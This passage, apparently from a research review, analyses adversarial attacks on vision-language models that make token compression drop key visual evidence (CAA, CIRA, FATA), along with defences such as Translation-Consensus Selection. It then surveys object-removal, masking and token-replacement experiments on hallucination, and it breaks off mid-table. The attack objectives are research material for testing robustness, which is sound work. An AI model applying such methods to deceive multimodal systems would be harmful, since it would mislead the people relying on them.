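That score, the Compression Sensitivity Gap, compares how much accuracy $M$ survives the attack with and without compression:

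$$\text{CSG} = \frac{M(\text{attacked, all tokens})}{M(\text{clean, all tokens})} - \frac{M(\text{attacked, compressed})}{M(\text{clean, compressed})}$$

When FastV kept a fifth of the tokens, CAA lowered LLaVA's accuracy on POPE from 88.4 to 36.3 per cent. Without compression, accuracy fell only from 97.8 to 92.0 per cent. The gap is 92.0/97.8 − 36.3/88.4, or 0.94 − 0.41 = 0.53. The printed formula has a different denominator in the first fraction, but the published CAA scores generally follow the version used here.

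Across three models, three datasets and three compression methods, CAA's gap averaged 47.61 per cent. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with 2.36 per cent for "baseline attacks", but the lower figure covers only random noise. Their other baseline, a standard attack optimised on the uncompressed model, cut LLaVA's accuracy on POPE to about 12 per cent with or without FastV. Its gap is negative in most settings because it harms the uncompressed model at least as much. Some of its printed gaps don't follow from the definition, including one of −0.43 where the accuracies give −0.02. CAA is much more selective than the standard attack, but it isn't more damaging overall.

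The attacker needs the model's weights and the details of the compression method. A second version works without them by adding a border to the photograph that covers about 30 per cent of the patches. The attack can change the border's pixels without limit, and it slightly suppresses attention to the original photograph. Images made on one model produced an average gap of 30 per cent on others, but the border was visible.

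### Compression-specific failures and restored tokens

A difference between two accuracy figures doesn't show which answers changed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, therefore test every attacked image twice, with all its tokens and with the compressed set. They count a compression-specific failure when the model

- answers correctly about the clean image with and without compression,
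- still answers correctly about the attacked image with all its tokens, and
- answers wrongly about the attacked image after compression.

By this definition, turning compression off always repairs the failure, so the evidence must still be in the image in a form the model can use. VIP and BCR differ because they leave the whole model unable to report the object.

Li and colleagues also tested whether restoring a few tokens is enough. They took images altered by the whole-image attack VEAttack and stopped each run at the first checkpoint with a compression-specific failure. Keeping the attacked features fixed, they swapped 7.5 per cent of the patches VisionZip had kept for the same number it had discarded. When VisionZip keeps 64 tokens, they exchange only four. They chose the tokens by computing how much strengthening each one would raise the probability of the correct answer.

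These guided swaps corrected 42.0 per cent of the failures, while random swaps of the same size corrected 17.4 per cent. Restoring the most helpful discarded tokens while removing kept ones at random corrected 33.4 per cent. Removing the least helpful kept tokens and replacing them at random corrected 28.0 per cent. The wrong answers therefore came partly from missing evidence and partly from the tokens that replaced it.

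The result shows that the choice of tokens can change the answer, but it doesn't offer a practical repair, because the tokens were selected using the correct answer. Some of them may have pushed the model towards "yes" without showing the object. Random swaps probably worked as often as they did because the researchers stopped at the first failure, when many answers were still close to changing back.

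### CIRA: reversing the ranking while preserving the content

Li and colleagues designed their own attack, CIRA (Compression-Induced Risk Attack), to produce these failures deliberately. It needs only the vision encoder and a rough range for the number of tokens kept, and it uses no questions or answers. Its score for each patch is the attention from the CLS token, averaged over three late encoder layers. In simplified notation, it maximises

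$$\text{corr}(s^{\text{adv}}, r^{\text{clean}}) - 0.8\sum_i \tilde{w}_i\, d_i, \qquad d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\cos(h_i^{\text{clean}}, h_i^{\text{adv}})\right)$$

The clean rank $r$ is 1 for the most important token, so the correlation rises when less important tokens get higher scores. The goal of the attack is therefore to reverse the whole ranking. The second term limits how far the displaced tokens' vectors $h$ change direction.

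The weight $\tilde{w}_i$ is larger for tokens that more compression settings would discard. If an attack moves a token from 20th to 100th place and the software may keep from 32 to 192 tokens, the token is lost at every setting from 32 to 99. That is 68 of the 161 possible settings, so its weight before normalisation is 0.42.

The main tests used LLaVA-1.5, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 1,000 questions each from POPE, TextVQA (reading text in photographs) and MME (perception and reasoning). Li and colleagues reused each altered image with four compression methods (VisionZip, VisPruner, PruMerge and FastV), each set to keep 32, 64, 128 or 192 tokens. They compared CIRA with VEAttack, CAA and CAGE, another attack from January 2026. CAGE is designed to corrupt the tokens that compression is likely to keep, so it does not rely on hiding evidence from the model.

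| Attack | Correct answers lost with all tokens | Compression-specific failures |
|---|---|---|
| CIRA | 6.92% | 20.35% |
| VEAttack | 45.95% | 5.49% |
| CAGE | 50.20% | 5.92% |
| CAA | 3.32% | 3.24% |

CIRA's failure rate rises from 12.04 per cent with 192 tokens to 28.78 per cent with 32. Its lead over VEAttack and CAGE is smaller than it appears in the table, because an image that already fails with all its tokens can't count as a compression-specific failure. Dividing each failure rate by the share of answers that stay correct with all tokens gives roughly 22 per cent for CIRA, 10 for VEAttack and 12 for CAGE.

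CIRA's lead also depends on the model and the task. With two newer models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, CIRA caused failures on 16 to 50 per cent of eligible TextVQA questions, depending on the compression method. On POPE, the range was only 4 to 11 per cent, and CAGE caused more failures than CIRA on InternVL3.5 under all four compression methods.

In an ablation with VisionZip, removing the ranking term from the objective lowers the failure rate from 18.22 to 3.68 per cent. Removing the preservation term hardly changes the failure rate (17.04 per cent), but it raises the share of correct answers lost when the model keeps all tokens from 6.92 to 23.10 per cent.

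The tokens originally in the top tenth are "preserved" only relative to the others. Their average drift $d$ is 12.4 per cent, a cosine similarity of about 0.75 to their clean vectors. Drift is largest in the lowest-ranked 40 per cent of tokens, which CIRA promotes, at 26.1 per cent (a similarity of about 0.48). The compressed model therefore loses the best evidence and receives heavily altered background tokens in its place, so its errors can't be attributed to missing evidence alone.

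### Why CAA scores so low in the CIRA tests

Different perturbation budgets are probably the main reason for the apparent conflict between CAA's failure rate of 3.24 per cent and its reported gap of 47.61 per cent. Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32/255 and tested nothing below 16/255, while Li and colleagues allowed up to 4/255. CAA may need the larger budget more than CIRA does, because CAA can change only the unimportant patches.

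The tests also used different questions. Zhang and colleagues kept only those that the model answered differently without the image, which makes losing visual evidence more damaging. CAA's own experiments matched the attack to a known compression method, whereas Li and colleagues reused each image with all four methods. But this mismatch can't explain much of the difference, because CAA targeted the second layer of the language model, where FastV makes its selection, and still caused failures in only about 3 per cent of cases with FastV on each dataset.

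CAA did far better on TextVQA with Qwen3-VL, where it produced a failure rate of 31 to 42 per cent even at a budget of 4/255. The low average is therefore specific to LLaVA and these settings. Running CAA on LLaVA with the same questions at both budgets would show how much the budget matters.

### Suppressing attention without damaging the content

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, use a loss that resembles VIP's attention term. Their attack, FATA, picks the 64 patches that receive the most attention from the CLS token in the clean image. It then reduces the attention to those patches while keeping their vectors pointing in the same direction:

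$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FATA}} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} s_i^{\text{adv}} + 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \cos(h_i^{\text{adv}}, h_i^{\text{clean}})$$

The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains the 64 patches and stays fixed throughout the run. Yan and colleagues allowed changes of only 2/255. They tested LLaVA-1.5 on questions that it answered correctly with the photograph but wrongly with a black image. They kept the smallest number of tokens that preserved at least 80 per cent of the clean accuracy.

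| Attack | Accuracy retained with all tokens | Failures after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Attention term only | 66.7% | 32.9% |
| Preservation term only | 98.5% | 14.5% |
| FATA (both terms) | 96.3% | 22.1% |
| CAA | 89.8% | 15.7% |
| CAGE | 36.6% | 43.1% |

The last column covers questions that the model answers correctly in the other three conditions. Even a perturbation optimised only to preserve the features causes failures in 14.5 per cent of these cases, presumably because answers become unstable when so few tokens remain. Suppressing attention as well raises the failure rate by 7.6 points. CAA's rate of 15.7 per cent is barely above the 14.5 per cent baseline, so it is weak evidence that CAA works on LLaVA at such a small perturbation budget.

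The first and third rows are relevant to the dispute between VIP and BCR. Attention suppression alone reduces LLaVA's accuracy by a third when the model keeps all the tokens, and adding a preservation term prevents most of that loss. CIRA's ablation shows the same pattern. So much of the harm from an attention attack seems to come from unintended changes to what the tokens contain, which supports the view that suppression damages the image. The evidence is indirect because both studies measured wrong answers rather than invented objects, and the preserved tokens were the suppressed ones rather than the background.

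The compression in these tests was also unusual because, after choosing which tokens to keep, the software refilled all 576 positions by copying the most similar kept token into each. If it discarded the dog's tokens, those positions might hold copies of the rug's, which is close to what a re-encoding attack aims for. The model still made mistakes, so an empty or zeroed position is clearly not necessary for a wrong answer. CIRA also caused failures with FastV, which drops tokens outright and likewise leaves no abnormal vector in their place.

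Yan and colleagues adapted FATA to Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5. After compression, failures averaged 46 per cent on Qwen3.5 and 40 per cent on InternVL3.5. These tests kept as few as one token in 18, and compression alone lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on clean images from 90 to 65 per cent. FATA lowered accuracy after compression further, to 48 per cent, but accuracy with all tokens was still 89 per cent.

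### Defences and adaptive attacks

Because the attacks depend on changing how patches are ranked, one possible defence is to make the ranking harder to change. Li and colleagues' Translation-Consensus Selection (TCS) ranks the patches in four versions of an image, the original and three copies shifted by seven pixels (half a patch). It aligns the four rankings, averages them and keeps the tokens with the best average. Important patches in clean images tend to rank highly in several versions, but with 32 tokens kept, 88 per cent of the tokens that CIRA had pushed into the top group were in that group in only one version.

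TCS lowered CIRA's failure rate with VisionZip from 18.22 to 3.39 per cent and changed average accuracy on clean images by at most about half a point. The vision encoder processes four images, but the language model needs no extra computation.

An adaptive version of CIRA, designed with knowledge of the defence, optimised a single perturbation across all four shifted images. The failure rate was 12.70 per cent under TCS, compared with 17.04 per cent without it. TCS therefore blocks only about a quarter of the adaptive attack's effect, although it blocks most of the effect of an attack designed without TCS in mind.

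Zhang and colleagues tried removing suspicious regions before the model processed the image. Removing the highest-ranked regions cut CAA's gap from 0.58 to 0.16 but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 98 to 85 per cent. Removing low-ranked regions did little to stop the attack. Yan and colleagues tested three detectors that flag attacked images. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the best one caught 50 per cent of FATA images and 53 per cent of CAA images.

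Compression can also protect a model if it discards the corrupted tokens. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) tests a pruning method called OOD-VTP on Qwen2.5-VL. On images attacked with CAGE, the model did better with OOD-VTP than with FastV or no compression, in both a visual question-answering test and a safety test. This is consistent with the CIRA results because CAGE corrupts the tokens likely to survive compression, while CIRA is designed to make compression discard useful ones.

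### Missed objects or invented ones

None of these attacks takes a region of interest (ROI) as input. They demote whatever tokens the model or its encoder treats as important, and those tokens might show the dog, the sofa or both. An attacker could presumably restrict the ranking loss to the dog's patches, but these studies did not test whether the model would then omit the dog and still describe the room.

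The main results also do not separate types of error. All the studies that used POPE combine missed and invented objects in a single accuracy figure. With PruMerge keeping 32 tokens, CIRA lowered LLaVA's accuracy on POPE from 70.1 to 50.3 per cent. A model would get about that score by always answering "no", which misses objects, or by always answering "yes", which invents them.

CAA's results suggest where the wrong answers come from. Because Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered differently without the image, a wrong answer to a yes/no question is usually the one it would have given with no image. With FastV, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on these POPE questions fell from 82 to 6 per cent under CAA, far below the 50 per cent or so expected from random answers, so it almost always gave its no-image answer. This fits the idea that a model falls back on what it expects when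 it loses the evidence. If its default is "no", however, the fallback would make it miss objects rather than invent them. The researchers could check which happened by counting the wrong "yes" and "no" answers they already have.

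## Experiments that cover or remove the object in the picture

Guesmi and Shafique's comparison of attacks includes no photographs in which the object is really gone. Other researchers have made thousands of them, mostly for other purposes, by covering an object or by removing it and filling in the background. A seamless edit leaves no visible hole that could cause a model to give a false report.

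If someone covers or removes the dog on the rug, the model may still report a dog, report something else, such as a cat, or say that part of the picture is covered. Attack papers count an answer that still reports the dog as failed concealment, and only an answer that reports something else as a hallucination. Most of the experiments on edited photographs measure how often the model still reports the covered or removed object, so their error rates are not directly comparable with the hallucination rates for VIP and BCR.

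### Why a black patch is itself a signal

Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for errors caused by the covering itself rather than by the loss of the image content beneath it. In one example, they blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, and ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. A vision transformer that received only the remaining patches still classified it as a flatworm in two of the three cases and as a sea slug in the other.

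ResNet-50's filters respond to the edges of a black square as they would to any other edge. Its output is also limited to ImageNet's 1,000 categories, none of which means "partly covered". A VLM could generate text stating that black squares hide most of the animal.

The bias also distorts tools that work by covering parts of an image. One such tool, LIME, explains a classifier's answer by hiding different parts of the image and estimating from the changes in the answer how much each part matters. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight cover colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations from two colours agreed little more than random ones would. Removing the parts that LIME ranked highest changed the network's answer about as quickly as removing parts in a random order. With a transformer and dropped patches, removing the top-ranked parts changed the answer faster than removing random ones.

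An experimenter who masks a dog and sees the answer change may have measured the effect of the mask rather than the dog's absence. The same problem applies to the masking baseline in Guesmi and Shafique's tests, though probably less strongly, because those VLMs have transformer encoders. Blacking out patches and dropping them remove the same evidence, but only blacking out leaves a visible hole, so comparing the two separates the effect of the hole from the effect of the missing evidence. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for objects that a VLM invents in its captions.

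### Removing the object without leaving a hole

Inpainting software fills a marked area with pixels that match the surroundings. To remove a dog from a picture of a rug, for example, it paints more rug where the dog was. In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) started with 500 COCO photographs and made 1,727 edited versions, each without one kind of object. A segmentation model outlined the object, and an inpainting model called LaMa filled the outlined area and a small margin around it. Human annotators then discarded or retouched poor results. They looked especially for shadows and leftover fragments, such as a cat's tail, that would reveal what had been removed.

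The researchers asked each model "Is there {object} in this image?" before and after the edit. Their main score, True Understanding (TU), is the share of removed objects for which the answer correctly changes from yes to no. InDecision (ID) is the share of answers about other objects that change, although those objects are still there or were never there:

$$\text{TU} = 100 \cdot \frac{N(\text{yes} \to \text{no})}{N(\text{removed objects})}, \qquad \text{ID} = 100 \cdot \frac{N(\text{changed answers})}{N(\text{other objects})}$$

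A model that always answered yes would be right about every object before its removal and still score zero on TU.

| Model | Yes before removal | Yes after removal | TU | ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.9% | 61.4% | 32.6 | 5.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 96.4% | 72.2% | 24.3 | 6.4 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 84.8% | 51.9% | 33.5 | 5.2 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 95.5% | 84.7% | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| Shikra 7B | 83.9% | 31.6% | 52.7 | 5.7 |
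| mPLUG-Owl2 7B | 96.7% | 72.1% | 24.6 | 7.0 |

Five of the six models reported the removed object in more than half of cases. The larger versions of LLaVA and InstructBLIP did worse than the smaller ones, mainly because they answered yes more often.

A habit of saying yes can't explain all of this. Moon and colleagues don't check this, but their published totals allow a rough calculation. LLaVA-1.5 7B's precision and recall imply about 4,430 false yes answers to the 17,825 questions whose right answer was no. If each edited photograph has one question about its removed object, which fits the totals, about 1,060 of those false answers concerned removed objects. The other 3,370 or so came from about 16,100 questions about objects that were never in the picture. The model therefore wrongly said yes to 21 per cent of the questions about objects that were never there, compared with 61 per cent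 for removed objects. For Shikra, the same calculation gives 10 and 32 per cent. Something specific to the removed object makes the model report it, either the scene it belonged to or some trace that the annotators missed.

The ID scores help show how much the edits damaged the rest of the image. An edit changed only 5 to 7 per cent of the answers about other objects, including every case where the model newly reported an absent object that the researchers asked about. Seamless removal therefore seems to cause few dog-to-cat substitutions, at least among the objects in the questions. Captions would be a better test. Moon and colleagues collected some, and in one example every model mentioned "people" in the background both before and after the edit that removed everyone. But they pooled the CHAIR scores for original and edited photographs, so we can't tell from them whether removal led to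 new objects in the captions.

### Memory, context and training

The models may also have been trained on the original photographs and memorized what was in them. Li, Zhou and colleagues built the POPEv2 benchmark by masking certain objects in models' training images, and found that models hallucinate more often on images they were trained on.

He and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using COCO's 2017 validation set, because the 2014 set may overlap with the training data. They also used LaMa to remove the objects, and checked by hand that no visible trace remained in their 5,504 pairs of photographs. LLaVA-1.5 7B recognised 99.8 per cent of the objects before removal, but answered correctly both before and after removal for only 39.2 per cent. It must therefore have reported that about 61 per cent of the removed objects were still there. This is almost the same rate as in BEAF,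 which uses the same split as POPE, so memory of particular photographs is probably not the main cause of this model's errors.

Across the 13 models in that study, the share of pairs with both answers right ranged from 9 per cent for InstructBLIP 13B to 68 per cent for Monkey-Chat. Part of Monkey-Chat's advantage comes from a tendency to answer that objects are absent, since it recognised only 86 per cent of them when they were present. Models that take in higher-resolution images generally did better, and He and colleagues suggest that InstructBLIP's Q-Former passes on too little detail. Both points would make sense if models rely more on context when their visual evidence is weak.

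The differences between kinds of object also look like an effect of context. LLaVA-1.5 7B was right about both photographs for 75 per cent of animals but only 13 per cent of appliances. Kitchens usually have ovens, so a model could infer an oven from the rest of the room after the oven has been removed, whereas a field is weaker evidence of a horse. Size and visibility also differ between these categories, so the pattern is at best weak evidence that context is the cause.

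He and colleagues blame training that teaches models what is in an image but rarely what is absent. To test a remedy, they trained LLaVA to give its answer a higher probability with the original photograph than with a copy from which they had removed the object mentioned most often. The share of pairs with both answers right rose from 39.2 to 61.7 per cent, whereas ordinary preference training on the same data left it at 38.9 per cent. On a separate benchmark, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 53.3 to 34.3 per cent, so the model hadn't merely learned to answer no.

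These figures make VIP's results look odd. In Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 reported the hidden object in only 1.7 per cent of attacked photographs, yet it reports about 61 per cent of objects that have actually been removed. The comparison is loose, because VIP's ImageNet photographs contain one large object and little context, while COCO scenes contain many contextual clues. But if an attack hides an object far better than deleting it does, the attack may also be supplying evidence for something else or pushing the model towards "no". Testing the model on inpainted versions of VIP's own photographs would show how much of the difference comes from the images.

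### Lists, relationships and counts

In *Behind the Magic, MERLIM*, Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues (2023) looked for the same error in open answers. They removed one object at a time from 4,183 COCO photographs, which gave 31,373 edited images, and asked models to list the objects in each image. For one photograph, InstructBLIP listed a small tennis racquet, and it gave the same list after the racquet was removed. The researchers call this a hidden hallucination because the answer for the original photograph looked correct but evidently didn't depend on the racquet being there.

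In photographs where the edit removed the only object of its kind, precision (the share of listed objects that are really there) fell by an average of 8.05 per cent for the five best models. This figure is a poor measure of hidden hallucinations, because precision can fall even when a model correctly stops listing the removed object. Suppose a model lists ten objects and five are right. If one of the five is removed and the model keeps listing it, precision falls from 50 to 40 per cent. If the model leaves it out, four of the nine listed objects are right and precision still falls, to 44 per cent.

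The other two tests are easier to interpret. Villa and colleagues asked yes/no questions about relationships, such as "Does the child have a tennis racquet?", and included some about plausible relationships that were false in both the original and edited photographs. Accuracy on the two versions differed by 16 points on average, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 62 to 25 per cent. When they removed one of several objects and asked for a count, every model's average error increased, as we would expect if the models kept counting the removed object.

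Villa and colleagues attribute these errors to the overall scene and to words the model has already written. In a gradient analysis, earlier words in the answer influenced the next word more than the image did.

The edits in BEAF, MERLIM and He and colleagues' tests remove objects without leaving a black patch or an adversarial perturbation. Apart from some retouching in BEAF, they change only the pixels in the filled area. If the removal was clean, the results show that expectation alone is enough to make a model report an object that isn't there.

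### How clean is an inpainted photograph?

Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) show in *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* how inpainting part of an image can lead to errors in its caption. They degraded the centre of each image, had versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion repaint it, and gave the original and repainted images to captioning models including LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. In the captions of the repainted images, "a man in a blue shirt" became a woman in a blue shirt, and a blue and white plane became "a blue truck with a tail".

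Some of these captions may be accurate. If Stable Diffusion painted a woman's face, "woman" correctly describes the new picture, and the caption counts as worse only because it is compared with the original. The truck with a tail looks more like a real confusion, because the picture has the generator's new content in the middle and the remains of a plane around it.

Captions changed most when Yashwante and colleagues completely masked the centre, and less when they blurred or compressed it. They take this to mean that abrupt edges disrupt the model's recognition of the object. But a blurred centre gives the generator a rough guide to what to paint, so it is more likely to restore the original man. The result doesn't separate the effect of the edges from that of the lost information.

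They also measured attention in a vision transformer separate from the captioning models. For each layer, they compared how the CLS token divided its attention over the patches before and after inpainting, using total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). The distance grew with depth and was larger in the inpainted centre than outside it in every layer. Attention to the rest of the image changed comparatively little, so widespread background damage is an unlikely cause of errors after inpainting.

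This is a reason for some caution about the removal experiments. Yashwante and colleagues asked the generator to reconstruct the missing area, whereas Moon and colleagues chose LaMa over diffusion models because it was better at removing objects. An artefact in the filled area could easily make a model detect something new, but the artefact is less likely to look like the removed object unless part of that object or its shadow remains.

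Moon and colleagues checked the removal by using CLIP to score how well the area matched the object's name. The average score fell from 53.7 to 47.9 after removal. Without a score for an unrelated object in the same place, it is hard to say whether that drop is large. The removal was clean if, for example, a patch of bare rug also scores about 48 for "dog".

### Objects with an essential part missing

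The models in these removal tests are old, and several have only 7 billion parameters. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested ten larger models, some of which newer versions have since replaced. To make the test images, they removed parts that people expect an object to have, such as an aeroplane's engines. They made most of the 118 edits with the image-editing model Nano Banana 2 and the rest with an eraser tool, and people checked every edit.

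The models had to choose whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original photographs, they chose one of the two "visible" answers 93 to 98 per cent of the time. The table gives their answers for the edited photographs, where "not visible" is correct. The last two columns show the share of correct answers when the researchers added a simulated object detector's result, which was always that the part had not been detected.

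| Model | Clearly visible | Hard to see | Not visible | Not visible, detector result before answering | Not visible, detector result after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 22.9% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 27.1% | 2.5% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.2% | 9.3% | 58.5% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 16.9% | 58.5% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
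| GPT-5.2 | 25.4% | 16.9% | 57.6% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| GLM 4.6V | 46.6% | 0.8% | 52.5% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.3% | 24.6% | 49.2% | 61.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 29.7% | 22.0% | 48.3% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 51.7% | 0.8% | 47.5% | 64.4% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 39.8% | 44.1% | 57.6% | 48.3% |

With so few images, sampling error alone is up to about 9 points either way, so the ranking means little. The ranking also depends on how we treat "hard to see". Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives the fewest correct answers but also the fewest confident false ones.

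Guo and colleagues treat the simulated detector as perfect and conclude that the models resist correction, which seems too harsh. The result came with "low confidence", which meant that the detector hadn't found the part, but a model could reasonably interpret it as an uncertain result. Real detectors also miss things. At its default threshold, OWLv2, one of the two detectors that Guo and colleagues tested, missed the part in 53 per cent of the original photographs and correctly found nothing in 84 per cent of the edited ones. Someone who thought the part equally likely to be present or missing should be only 61 per cent sure that it was missing after a "not detected" from OWLv2 (0.84 / (0.84 + 0.53)). It therefore isn't obviously unreasonable for a model to rely mostly on its own reading of the picture.

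Other forms of help made little difference. Tools for cropping and adjusting the picture changed accuracy by about five percentage points or less in the three models that used them. GPT-5.2 was right 65.3 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 57.6 per cent at the highest reasoning setting, a drop that could be noise. One model cropped a picture so that it clearly showed an aeroplane without its horizontal stabiliser, then said the crop had cut the stabiliser off. Models also sometimes said that something was blocking the view of a missing part, so an experimenter shouldn't automatically count "it's covered" as a correct answer.

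There is again no visible hole, and the expectation is extremely strong because nearly every aeroplane in the training data has engines. The test is therefore good evidence that expectation can override a picture even in capable models. It can't show how much the strength of the expectation matters, because the researchers didn't also remove optional parts from the same objects. They also didn't ask about parts the object never had, which would have measured how often each model outputs "visible" regardless of the picture.

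### Visible covering for privacy

People who blur or mask parts of photographs to protect their privacy deliberately leave the change visible. *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models* (Chaudhari, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared blurring and masking on 736 photographs of 11 landmarks. The paper describes one technique as removing the sensitive object, but the technique actually blurs it. LLaVA-1.5 answered eight questions about each version of a photograph, such as where it was taken and what job the person in it has.

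The answers for blurred photographs had an average cosine similarity of 75 per cent to those for the originals, and the answers for masked photographs had an average of 74 per cent. These scores are weak evidence of whether the answers were true. "The image is located in Paris" and "The image is located in London" are similar sentences, but the second would be false if the photograph showed the Eiffel Tower.

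Chaudhari and colleagues also score how much private information an answer contains, from 0 to 1, and define privacy gain as

$$G = P(\text{original answer}) - P(\text{answer after covering})$$

The privacy score was at most 0.1 for 90 per cent of answers after blurring and 86 per cent after masking. This comparison leaves out the original photographs, many of which contained little private information. For the question about the user's marital status, the average gain was negative, so answers contained more apparent private information after the covering. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that hallucination or misinterpretation may explain this. If LLaVA made up a spouse, the privacy score would count it as a leak even though the answer contained no real information about the user. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't check the answers against the truth, so their results don't show whether the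 covering prompted LLaVA to invent details or whether it was making ordinary guesses.

In *Beyond Blanket Masking*, Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues (2025) show much more clearly what a black mask does. They used 1,028 photographs that blind and low-vision people had taken of private objects, such as fake bank cards and medical records. They masked the whole object, all the text related to it, or only high-risk details such as card numbers, and then asked three VLMs whether the object was in the image. To see whether the mask affected the rest of the picture, they also inserted other household objects and asked about those. The figures below are the probability of "yes" for the private object and accuracy for the inserted one.

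| Model | Private object, no mask | High-risk details masked | All related text masked | Whole object masked | Inserted object, no mask | Inserted object, whole private object masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.572 | 0.437 | 0.286 | 0.035 | 0.755 | 0.816 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.806 | 0.647 | 0.530 | 0.145 | 0.975 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.915 | 0.871 | 0.823 | 0.435 | 0.845 | 0.967 |

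Blacking out an object did not generally make these models report it. LLaVA-1.6 almost stopped reporting the hidden object, whereas older LLaVA models reported most of the objects that LaMa had removed without a visible trace. Differences between the photographs matter, since a tennis court suggests a ball more strongly than a table top suggests a bank card. A black box may also indicate to the model that part of the picture is hidden. Gemma-3 remained fairly likely to answer yes, perhaps because of the outline of the mask. Some masks were also imperfect, and people rated the full-object masks 4.2 out of 5 on average.

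Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues inserted objects to test for background damage and found none. All three models recognised the inserted objects slightly better after the private object was masked, perhaps because it no longer competed for attention. But the researchers chose the eight objects that the models recognised most confidently, so they could have missed slight damage. The test also doesn't show whether the models would have invented a different object, because the researchers asked only about objects they had covered or added.

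The researchers' closest test of whether a model admits that it can't see something used real questions from blind users, which models had to label as answerable or unanswerable. They picked questions that don't depend on high-risk details, such as a request for a customer service number. Models called more of these questions answerable, by 11 per cent on average, when only the high-risk details were masked than when the whole object was. When a black box covers the whole document, "unanswerable" is the right label. But models called fewer than 40 per cent of questions answerable for every type of object, partly because many photographs were too blurred to read, so an "unanswerable" label doesn't show that the model noticed the mask.

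## Experiments that remove tokens or block attention inside the model

Researchers who control the running model can suppress an object without changing the photograph. Given a photograph of a dog, for example, they overwrite the dog's visual tokens, or stop other tokens from attending to them, and check whether the model still reports a dog. This avoids adding new content to the image, which editing out an object always does and an optimised perturbation can do. Most of these experiments come from interpretability research, which studies how models compute their answers. They aim to find where a VLM stores information about an object, but they also indicate how much someone would have to suppress to hide one.

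### Replacing an object's tokens with an average

Neo and colleagues introduced the basic design in October 2024. They chose simple COCO photographs with a small object that was the only one of its kind, and replaced its tokens with the average visual token before LLaVA-1.5's language model received them. The object took up about 13 of the 576 tokens on average. They then asked the model to describe the image or to say whether the object was in it. In a third test, on 100 photographs, they asked an open question such as "What is on the bed?" and started the model's answer with "It is a". The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong.

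| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and one ring of neighbours (33.4) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours (60) | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Tokens that contributed most to the answer (40) | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random tokens (40) | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random tokens (250) | 24.4% | 0% | 16.7% |

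The fourth row uses integrated gradients, a method that estimates each token's contribution to an answer. Replacing the tokens it selected did less damage than replacing a smaller number in and around the object. Neo and colleagues also tested "register" tokens, a few background tokens that have unusually long vectors and that earlier work had linked to information about the whole image. Replacing them changed at most 5 per cent of the answers. Information about an object is evidently concentrated near its position in the image.

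Information about the object isn't confined to its own patches. When only the object's own tokens were replaced, LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" for 85 per cent of the objects. This is surprising because Neo and colleagues had kept only photographs in which the model stopped identifying the object once they covered it with noise. The noise covered the object before the encoder ran, whereas the tokens were replaced afterwards, when neighbouring tokens had probably picked up some information about the object. That would explain why replacing the neighbouring tokens as well has such a large effect. Part of the difference could also come from the noise, if it makes the model more likely to answer "no".

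The exact figures for LLaVA-1.5 are uncertain because they probably come from only about 40 photographs, although the filtered collection contains 4,318. Every percentage for descriptions and yes/no questions matches a whole number out of 39, or out of 41 for random tokens (15.38 per cent, for example, is 6 out of 39). In LLaVA-Phi, a related model whose yes/no figures fit a sample of 488, adding one ring of neighbours also increased the effect, from 28 per cent of yes answers changed with exact replacement to 86 per cent.

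Object information also stays at the object's token positions as the tokens pass through the language model. Neo and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer to find the closest word. In LLaVA-1.5, 24 per cent of the tokens at an object's position gave the object's name in the best layer for each image, typically about three quarters of the way through the model. The figure for Qwen2-VL was only 6.5 per cent. The other tokens may still hold information about the object, since the lens detects only information that already resembles a word.

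### More objects and a newer model

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* applies mean replacement to 2,248 objects in 1,720 COCO photographs and adds the newer InternVL3.5. In separate tasks, the models had to list the objects in each image and give coordinates for a box around a named object. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of target objects that the model listed. The second is its localisation score, the share of boxes whose overlap with the correct box met a threshold, averaged over three thresholds.

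| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 / 35.3 | 65.3 / 47.0 | 83.3 / 72.6 |
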